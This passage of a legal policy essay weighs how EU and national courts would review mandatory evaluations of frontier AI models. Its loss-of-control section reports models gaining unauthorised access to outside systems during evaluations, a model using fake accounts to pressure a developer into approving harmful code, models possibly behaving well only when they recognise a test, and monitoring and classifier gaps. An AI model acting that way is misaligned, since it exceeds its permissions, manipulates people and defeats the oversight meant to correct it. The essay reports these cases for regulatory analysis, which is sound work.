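More serious measures need stronger evidence. According to the background in the General Court's *Judgments nº T-636/17 of Tribunal General de la Unión Europea* (2019), ECHA listed bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, as a substance of very high concern because there was scientific evidence of "probable serious effects" on health. Four years before the listing, it had held back from ordering tests on the same concern, partly because American laboratories were already studying it. The AI Act also requires stronger evidence for more serious measures.

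| What the authority wants | Evidence under REACH | Nearest power in the AI Act | Condition in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing information | A potential risk, which one weak study does not establish | Article 91 request | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
| New tests | A potential risk, a need to clarify it and a realistic prospect of better risk management | Article 92 evaluation | Information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
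| Measures against the danger | For the list of very high concern, probable serious effects | Article 93 request for mitigation | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |

#### How far the analogy goes

REACH does not bind the AI Office, and a court might not copy its three conditions exactly. REACH is expressly based on the precautionary principle, while the AI Act has no equivalent clause. That difference is probably small, because Mougan and colleagues treat precaution as a binding principle of EU administrative law, and the Code of Practice also refers to it.

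The lack of settled test methods matters more. ECHA could order studies under international guidelines, and the Board relied on those methods being the state of the art. Few AI evaluations have a comparable standard, so the Commission would have to defend the method as well as the need for a test.

The procedures also differ. According to ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions*, the Board of Appeal can review scientific questions more intensively than the EU courts. The AI Office has no such board, so a provider that disputes the science must go directly to the courts, which will look mainly for manifest errors. An appeal to the Board also automatically suspends the order. BASF's appeal moved its deadline from September 2016 to December 2018. The company then asked for a further suspension, which the General Court (2017) refused, partly because BASF had not stated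 its size or turnover. A delay of more than two years is tolerable for a chemical that stays on the market for decades, but it would make an order to test an AI model useless.

### Applying the conditions to AI

ECHA's Board treats a potential risk as a combination of harmful properties and exposure. For an AI model, the harmful properties correspond to what it can do, and exposure corresponds to who can use it, on what terms and with which safeguards. The AI Act's scientific panel can also supply evidence by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The case for testing is stronger for some of the main risks than for others.

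#### Cyberattacks

The potential risk is easiest to show for cyberattacks. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and said the group broke into a small number of its targets. Tests on the UK's simulated networks then showed how much the strongest models had improved by late 2026.

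With so much evidence, the second condition is the harder one to meet. In *BASF Grenzach*, the Court assumed, without deciding, that an authority may not order tests if existing information settles whether the risk exists. OpenAI could rely on this to resist a repeat of the Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Commission would need to identify something still unknown, such as whether the model's safeguards hold. For a provider whose model has comparable training but no published cyber results, the need to clarify whether the risk exists is obvious.

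The third condition should cause little trouble, since a provider can respond to a bad result by tightening its filters or vetting users.

#### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is mixed, which helps a regulator that wants to order a test. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. According to the International AI Safety Report, several developers took similar steps that year.

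A provider would respond by citing the 2025 laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from language models. BASF similarly relied on negative fish studies, and the Commission could reply much as ECHA did, that the trial was not sensitive enough to rule out a moderate effect. But the Commission must include this criticism in its decision. If it ignored the trial, the provider would have a good argument that the Commission had not examined the evidence carefully.

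A model behind an API is safer than one with public weights only if its filters work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of the same name, reports that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, for eleven months. Testing those filters would have had a realistic chance of improving risk management, so a regulator may find it easier to justify ordering a test of safeguards than another trial with volunteers.

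#### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This is the risk that a provider can most plausibly call "purely hypothetical". No such catastrophe has happened, and the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, though they were improving in relevant areas.

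Some of the behaviour that would lead to such a catastrophe has already occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of bad intentions, because a model that believed its instructions would have thought the targets were fake. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. The company found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny helped to produce the evidence.

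XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a more troubling case from a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models realising they were being tested. An evaluation designed to separate these explanations would clearly meet the need to clarify.

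The most useful assessment of the wider risk concerns misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered severe hidden misalignment across all situations very unlikely. It listed limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

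The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

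In court, a provider could point to the agreement in this review that the risk was low. The Commission could answer that this finding becomes outdated as models improve, and that independent experts doubted whether the company would notice when that happened. The Commission's argument is stronger under the REACH conditions, because a potential risk that current methods might miss needs clarifying.

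METR's later work on automated AI research, where AI speeds up the development of stronger AI, raises the same difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. A regulator that relies on public documents therefore gets the conclusion without most of the reasons for it, and would have a specific reason to use the Act's information powers to ask for the rest.

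The third condition is the hardest to meet for loss of control. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, a good result changes little. The Commission would do better to test the controls around the model, such as monitoring and secure test environments. A METR evaluator who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026 found a specific fault that engineers could repair. An order to establish in general whether a model is "aligned" would be much less useful, because nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

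#### Companies that publish little

Most of this evidence comes from companies that volunteered for outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which chose to take part. A regulator therefore has less evidence to justify requiring evaluations from a company that refuses outside scrutiny.

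The Commission could fill the gap with evidence from similar models. If two companies train models on similar data with similar amounts of computing power, a dangerous ability in one is a reason to suspect it in the other. Similarly, chemicals law sometimes lets companies predict one substance's properties from tests on a closely related one. The inference is weaker for AI, because training methods differ and companies keep them secret. It should still be enough to show a potential risk, and the provider can rebut it with its own results.

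### Evidence for the law itself

A challenge to Article 55 itself, rather than to a single order, would concern the evidence the legislature had in 2024. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment is little help because it predates the rules for general-purpose models.

After *Amazon*, that gap alone would not make Article 55 disproportionate, but the EU would need other evidence. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17, 2019), a challenge to stricter firearms rules, the Court of Justice accepted that the legislature may skip an impact assessment when the particular situation requires doing so and the legislature has enough other information to judge proportionality. That information may come from any source, including public ones.

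The legislature must still be able to show that it considered the relevant facts. In 2006 the EU Court of Justice annulled a cotton subsidy scheme (C-310/04) because the EU had left certain labour costs out of its calculation of how profitable cotton was to grow. This is the best precedent for an AI provider challenging mandatory evaluations. The provider would argue that nobody had officially estimated the cost of evaluations, delays and leaks.

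The EU could point to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which it and 28 countries recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Future Society's cost estimate was also public by then. But early trials had found little evidence of such harm. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that language models made no significant difference to the quality of biological attack plans. A court would probably find the record thin but sufficient, because the law only required testing and let the Commission adjust the threshold as knowledge improved. The stronger evidence of 2025 and 2026 could not formally validate a law that was invalid when adopted, though it would make judges less inclined to call the legislature's forecast manifestly wrong.

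### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should follow credible evidence about AI's risks and also help to produce it. They proposed incentives for companies to evaluate models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers.

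Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for more evidence can delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies used them to do for decades. They also argued that the available evidence about AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and harms without precedent leave no record. They concluded that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks, and listed 15 measures that would help.

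Both papers call for governments to make evidence easier to obtain, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. People who worry most about useless rules will want strong evidence before the state restricts a technology, while those more worried about late action will point out that the companies control much of the evidence and gain from its absence. Anthropic's redactions support the second concern, even if its reasons for them were good.

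An evaluation duty fits both positions better than a ban or a licence would, because it mainly produces information. That alone does not justify the duty, since a test that delays a release by a month or exposes a model's weights restricts a company as much as many substantive rules do. Research can also go on forever, because almost every result raises another question. The third REACH condition guards against this better than either paper's general principle, because it requires the regulator to explain what it could do with the answer. As Mougan and colleagues point out, the work on evidence-based policy does not settle how much evaluation effort the law can demand.

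The Commission's 2000 communication adds that precautionary measures must remain open to review. If one kind of required evaluation kept producing results that changed nobody's decisions, providers could use that record to demand that the AI Office stop requiring it.

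## How national constitutional courts would test the same duty

The EU courts would probably uphold a general evaluation duty and look more closely at individual orders. National constitutions protect different rights and leave different amounts of discretion to the legislature, so the same duty could survive in one country and partly fail in another.

Suppose a country's law requires the developer of a frontier model to give an approved outside evaluator four weeks of access before release, including to versions without safety measures. The developer must pay for the tests and publish the results, but may then release the model whatever the evaluator found. The law burdens developers with delay and cost, outsiders' access to their secrets, and compulsory publication.

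### Germany

In Germany, a developer would rely on Article 12 of the constitution (the Basic Law), which protects the freedom to choose and practise an occupation. Companies from other EU countries can also invoke it, but those from outside the EU generally cannot, so a US developer would have to sue through a German subsidiary. A German law imposing this duty would also conflict with the AI Act, which sets uniform rules for the whole EU.

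Under Germany's Pharmacy judgment, rules on how a company practises its trade need only reasonable grounds of public interest. A requirement to test for four weeks is such a rule, unless it costs so much that small firms cannot enter the market. The Federal Constitutional Court then applies the suitability, necessity and balancing tests in turn. A law is suitable if it might further its aim. It fails the necessity test only if a milder alternative would clearly work as well in every respect. A developer that proposed API access instead of deeper access would therefore have to remove any serious doubt that evaluators would learn as much.

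The court also gives the legislature a margin of prediction, meaning some freedom to act on forecasts that may turn out wrong. The leading case is the Co-determination judgment of 1 March 1979. A 1976 law had given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff, and companies and employers' associations predicted that this would paralyse management. The court said that judges may look only for obvious errors in a forecast, ask whether it is tenable, or examine its content intensively. The choice depends on the subject, how reliable a forecast can be, and the importance of the interests at stake. In this case the court asked whether the legislature's forecast was tenable and upheld the law, but said that the legislature would have to correct the law if the forecast proved wrong.

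In November 2021, reviewing pandemic curfews and limits on social contact, the court added that when the science is unsettled, the legislature need only make a proper and tenable assessment of the available information. A forecast that models might help criminals attack hospitals would easily meet that standard. The legislature's duty to correct mistakes would matter more over time, because it would have to reconsider the law if outside evaluators found nothing in five years that developers had missed.

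The Constitutional Court would look more closely at access to secrets, because Article 12 also protects business secrets. When competitors of Deutsche Telekom challenged its approved prices, the administrative courts ordered its cost calculations disclosed to them. In 2006 the Constitutional Court held that this order gave too little weight to the company's secrets. An evaluator who doesn't work for a rival and must keep the secrets confidential is much less of a threat, so the law would need rules on independence and confidentiality like those in the AI Act's implementing regulation.

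#### The 2020 judgment on the ECB's bond purchases

German judges have also criticised how the EU's Court of Justice applies proportionality. From 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) bought about €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation. Several Germans complained that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy into economic policy, which belongs mainly to the member states. The Court of Justice found no manifest error and upheld the programme in *Weiss* (C-493/17, 2018).

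On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling, calling the Court of Justice's proportionality review "not comprehensible". The Court of Justice had largely accepted the ECB's account of its aims and had not weighed the programme's effects on savers, pensions, house prices, public debt and companies that would otherwise have failed. The German court held that without this weighing nobody could tell where monetary policy ended. It barred Germany's central bank from taking part in the programme after three months unless the ECB showed it had considered these effects. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament was satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them the same year.

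A developer would probably fail if it used the German Constitutional Court's 2020 judgment to challenge Article 55 of the AI Act, even though the General Court's review in *Amazon* was about as light as the review in *Weiss*. The 2020 judgment concerned the division of powers between the EU and its members, and German judges intervene only when an EU body has obviously overstepped its powers in a way that significantly shifts that division. A testing rule for products sold across the internal market is unlikely to meet that standard. On fundamental rights, the German court leaves the review of EU laws to the Court of Justice as long as the EU's protection remains essentially equivalent to that of the German constitution.

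The judgment is more useful as a warning to document how a measure's side effects were weighed. The ECB ended the dispute by showing that it had weighed them, and the AI Office could do the same in its reasons for each order.

### Canada

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects neither property nor the freedom to run a business, so a developer could not use it to challenge a four-week delay or a €2 million bill. The developer would have to challenge the law's other two burdens under section 8, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, or section 2(b), which protects expression, including the freedom not to speak.

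Once a Canadian court finds that a law restricts a Charter right, the government must justify the restriction under section 1. The test comes from *R v Oakes* (1986), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that the state must show a pressing and substantial objective, a rational connection between the law and that objective, minimal impairment of the right, and proportionality between the law's effects and its aim. Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, and the drug law of the time presumed that anyone caught with a drug was dealing in it unless they proved otherwise. The presumption failed the rational connection requirement because having a small amount of a drug does not suggest that someone sells it.

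Since then, most laws that fail have failed at minimal impairment. The government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which gives it a reason to study the alternatives. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged an advertising ban and a duty to print unattributed health warnings on cigarette packets. The government had refused to release its research on milder advertising restrictions. The Supreme Court struck down both rules, partly because the government had not shown that a partial ban, or warnings attributed to it, would work less well. An AI regulator that withheld a study showing that API access is nearly as informative as access to the weights would be in the same position.

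Canadian courts also accept less effective alternatives than the EU's necessity step does. *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren* (2009) concerned a rule requiring a photograph on every driving licence. Members of a religious community refused to be photographed because of their faith. The majority explained that an alternative need not achieve the aim to exactly the same degree, as long as it does so in a real and substantial way. It nevertheless upheld the rule, because exemptions would have seriously weakened a system meant to prevent identity fraud.

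This difference matters most to the hypothetical law when a developer makes a minor update to a tested model. The developer's own tests, plus an outside check of the records, might achieve most of the safety benefit without giving outsiders new access. In the EU, an alternative that achieves only most of the benefit does not defeat a law at the necessity step. In Canada it might, if the law restricts a Charter right and the government has no evidence that the remaining benefit matters. But the Supreme Court allows Parliament to choose from a range of reasonable solutions, and a law that exempted minor updates would probably survive. Canadian law gives regulated businesses a lower expectation of privacy than individuals, so a developer would struggle to show that access limited to testing was an unreasonable search.

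### United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court may declare an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. Courts can quash regulations and individual orders, so a developer would do better to challenge an order made under the law than the law itself. The developer could argue that the order restricts its property rights, which the Convention protects.

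*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) is the leading UK case on proportionality. In 2009 the Treasury ordered the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court asked whether the aim was important enough to justify restricting a right, whether the order was rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the order struck a fair balance between the bank and the community. By five votes to four, it held that the order was unlawful, because any Iranian bank with international business posed the same risk of helping Iran finance weapons and the Treasury had not explained why it singled out this one. A separate majority held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before making the order.

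The order in *Bank Mellat* failed at rational connection, a step that most measures pass easily. A regulator that ordered four weeks of testing for one developer and none for a rival with an equally capable model would risk the same result. An order against one company could still be lawful if it rested on better evidence, such as a recent failure in that company's monitoring. *Bank Mellat* would not help a developer challenge a rule that covers every model above a threshold.

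The British test for milder alternatives is close to the Canadian one, from which it partly derives. Lord Reed, who dissented on the outcome but whose wording later courts often quote, asked whether a milder measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. That wording allows for a slightly less effective alternative, but in security matters judges usually let the government decide how much loss of effectiveness is acceptable.

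### The United States

The US Constitution has no general proportionality test. Judges choose a standard of review based on the right a law affects, so they would review each part of the hypothetical law separately.

#### Delay and cost

Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, meaning a legitimate purpose that the law might conceivably serve. *Williamson v Lee Optical* (1955) concerned an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from fitting lenses into new frames without a prescription. The US Supreme Court accepted that this might be a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases" but upheld the law because weighing its advantages and disadvantages was a job for the legislature. A duty to test AI models would therefore pass even if it cost ten times as much as an almost equally good alternative.

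A federal agency has less freedom than Congress because courts can set aside arbitrary agency rules. In *Michigan v EPA* (2015), the Environmental Protection Agency had decided to regulate mercury from power plants without considering the cost, which it later estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was unreasonable. An agency that ordered evaluations under a broadly worded statute would probably have to consider their cost, though it would not have to show that its order was the least burdensome option.

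Developers might also argue that the ban on release before testing restricts speech. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which people cannot read as they read code. The argument is stronger for a company that publishes its weights than for one that sells answers through an API.

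#### Access to the model

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of business premises and records. It would also apply to private evaluators carrying out a legal duty, as it did to private railway companies that tested their staff for drugs under federal rules in *Skinner v Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989).

In *Marshall v Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. Such a warrant is easy to obtain, since the agency can rely on a neutral inspection plan and does not have to suspect a breach. The Court exempts closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement. In *New York v Burger* (1987), it allowed surprise inspections of a vehicle dismantler's yard because the state had a substantial interest, the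 inspections were necessary, and the law limited their time, place and scope. In *Los Angeles v Patel* (2015), it refused to extend the exception to hotels and named only four industries that it had covered: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle dismantling. AI development would be hard to add to that list while few rules govern it.

Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. Its rule failed because a hotel could not obtain review from a neutral decision-maker before it had to comply or face a penalty. The hypothetical law could avoid this defect by letting a developer challenge an access order before a judge before complying. The judge would ask whether the order was within the agency's power, specific enough, relevant and not unreasonably burdensome. This is close to the EU's test for information requests, except that a company in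 the EU normally has to comply while its case is pending.

An order to hand over weights could also amount to taking property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, but it found a possible taking only for data that Monsanto had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. A developer that hands over secrets under a law with no such guarantee has a weaker claim, and even a successful claim normally leads to compensation and does not stop the testing.

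#### Published results

The publication requirement is the part of the duty most likely to fail, because the First Amendment also restricts the government's power to compel speech.

*Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set the easiest standard for a state to meet. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such advertisements to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty reasonably relates to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio's interest was preventing deception.

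*NIFLA v Becerra* (2018) limited that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services the clinics did not provide and a controversial subject. Unlicensed clinics had to state in their advertisements that they had no licence. This requirement probably failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was too burdensome. The objection to hypothetical harm resembles the one in *Pfizer*, but here it protects speech rather than trade.

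In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports would express opinions on contested subjects and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. It found that the law probably failed this test, and California gave up the contested provisions in a settlement in 2025.

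The newest precedent, *Chamber of Commerce v Sanchez* of 9 November 2026, is the most useful for evaluation duties. It concerned two California climate laws, and Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind in any US state. The Ninth Circuit distinguished between the disclosures by their content (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

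| What companies had to disclose | What the court decided | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Their own emissions and those from the energy they buy | Probably lawful, under intermediate scrutiny | Scores from tests already run, and safety incidents |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Probably unlawful, under strict scrutiny | How customers or criminals use the model |
| Climate-related financial risks | Probably unlawful, under strict scrutiny | How likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe |

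Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest. The court accepted that giving investors accurate data on companies' own emissions was such an interest. It rejected another justification, preventing misleading advertising, because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled anyone.

The climate-risk reporting requirement failed because companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. Unlike the General Court when it reviewed business freedom in *Amazon*, a US court that applies strict scrutiny can strike down a disclosure rule simply because a milder measure was available.

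As another alternative for emissions outside a company's control, the judges suggested that the state produce the estimates itself. In AI, the equivalent would be a government laboratory testing the model and publishing its findings. Such a law would not compel the developer to speak, but it would require more access to the model, so it would replace a First Amendment problem with a Fourth Amendment problem that is easier to solve.

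### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two main state laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish and report, so neither goes as far as the hypothetical law.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law does not require outside testing, but a company that promises it in its framework must carry it out. With each new model, these larger developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets from these documents. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state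 within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November.

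Under *Sanchez*, California could probably defend the incident reports and the disclosure of test results, because both contain facts about the developer's own product. The risk assessments are harder to defend, because estimating the chance that a model helps cause more than 50 deaths means predicting uncertain events, as the climate reports did. California has two good replies. SB 53 lets developers design their own frameworks, whereas the climate law made companies use one the state prescribed. The risk also comes from the product being sold, so the information is closer to a safety warning than to a political view. Neither reply is certain to succeed, especially as AI safety becomes more partisan.

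A New York law with nearly the same text might fare better. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, is not bound by the Ninth. In a 2009 case about calorie counts on restaurant menus, it applied the lenient *Zauderer* standard even though the city's purpose was to reduce obesity, not to prevent deception. Courts could therefore uphold one law and strike down the other until the Supreme Court settles the question.

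#### Burdens on trade between states

A developer could also argue that a state may not regulate companies based elsewhere. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and judges have read this as also limiting state laws, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A law that discriminates against businesses from other states almost always fails. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat all large developers alike, so a court would apply *Pike v Bruce Church* (1970) and ask whether the burden on trade between states is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefits.

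The closest American equivalent to strict proportionality is the balancing test under the Commerce Clause, which weighs a state law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. Judges dislike it, and Justice Scalia compared it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. In *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), pig farmers challenged California's ban on pork from animals kept in very small spaces. Most of the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. Three justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral and health benefits, and four thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden on trade between states. An AI developer challenging a state's evaluation duty would face the same difficulty. Its complaint that it must obey conflicting rules is also weaker because the two state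 AI laws are similar. The argument would be stronger if several states each demanded four weeks of testing by their own evaluators.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Elon Musk's company xAI has led the litigation, challenging narrower or different laws. Its case against California's AB 2013 is the most relevant to testing, because that law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. PPC Land reports that xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, xAI relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

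In early March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but a suspension requires more than a possibility. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Amazon lost several of its arguments before the General Court for a similar reason, so a developer challenging an evaluation duty needs specific evidence in both the US and the EU.

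xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the principle behind the law in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that AI companies control the information people need about their systems. The Ninth Circuit considered the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The outcome will probably show whether the judges see facts about how a company built a model as more like emissions data or more like climate forecasts.

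A second case ended without a ruling on the constitutional questions. Colorado's AI Act would have required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued, and in April the Justice Department asked to join on its side, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) describes this as the latest step in a Trump administration campaign against state AI rules. Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause (*Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, Bloomberg Government, 2026), and a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until the court decided on an injunction. By July the state had repealed the law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The equal protection argument has little bearing on tests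 for cyber or biological capabilities, but the case showed that a lawsuit backed by the federal government can stop a state law before any judge has ruled on whether it is constitutional.

The Justice Department also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. As of August, a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

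### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end most of these disputes, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot override a state law on its own, so the task force has to win in court with arguments like those above.

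The 2026 proposals would override state AI laws and impose federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that outside auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

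Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A day later, St. George (2026) wrote in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote was expected soon.

A federal audit duty would be easier to defend under the Constitution than a state one, because the dormant Commerce Clause does not limit Congress. A rational basis would be enough to justify the cost. The First and Fourth Amendments would still apply, so the law would have to keep reports confidential or limit publication to facts, and let developers contest access orders. A power to block releases would raise much harder questions. Developers would argue that it amounted to a licence to speak,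 and courts would ask what standard of danger the government applied and how quickly a company could appeal.

### Which system asks most of the regulator

The answer depends on which of the law's burdens a developer attacks.

| | Delay and cost | Access | Publication | Step most likely to cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Full three-step test, with a tenable forecast | Full test, with weight for business secrets | Full three-step test | Balancing, if evaluators see valuable secrets |
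| **Canada** | No Charter right | Must be reasonable | Full *Oakes* test | Minimal impairment |
| **United Kingdom** | Fair balance, with wide discretion | Fair balance, with wide discretion | Proportionality, as a limit on expression | Rational connection, if an order singles out one company |
| **United States** | Any rational basis | Review before compliance | Intermediate or strict scrutiny for much of it | Narrow tailoring, for forecasts and opinions |

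German courts would examine the testing itself most closely, because only in Germany, of the four countries, can a company make the state justify every week of delay under a full proportionality test. The state would usually succeed, because the courts give the legislature leeway in its predictions. Canadian courts put the heaviest burden of proof on the government over alternatives, but only once the law restricts a Charter right. British judges have the least power over an Act of Parliament, but they may still review an unexplained order strictly.

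American courts would look less closely than other national courts at whether testing is worthwhile, and more closely at what a company must say in public. An American legislature could remove much of the legal risk by having developers report to the regulator in confidence. The public would then learn less, and outside researchers could not check whether the tests were any good.

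## How the test can undervalue rare catastrophes

A regulator defending an evaluation order has to show how bad the feared harm would be and how good its evidence is. Both are hard to show for a disaster that could kill millions of people but has never happened. There are five separate reasons to think the proportionality test may give such disasters too little weight, some more convincing than others.

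### A ceiling on severity

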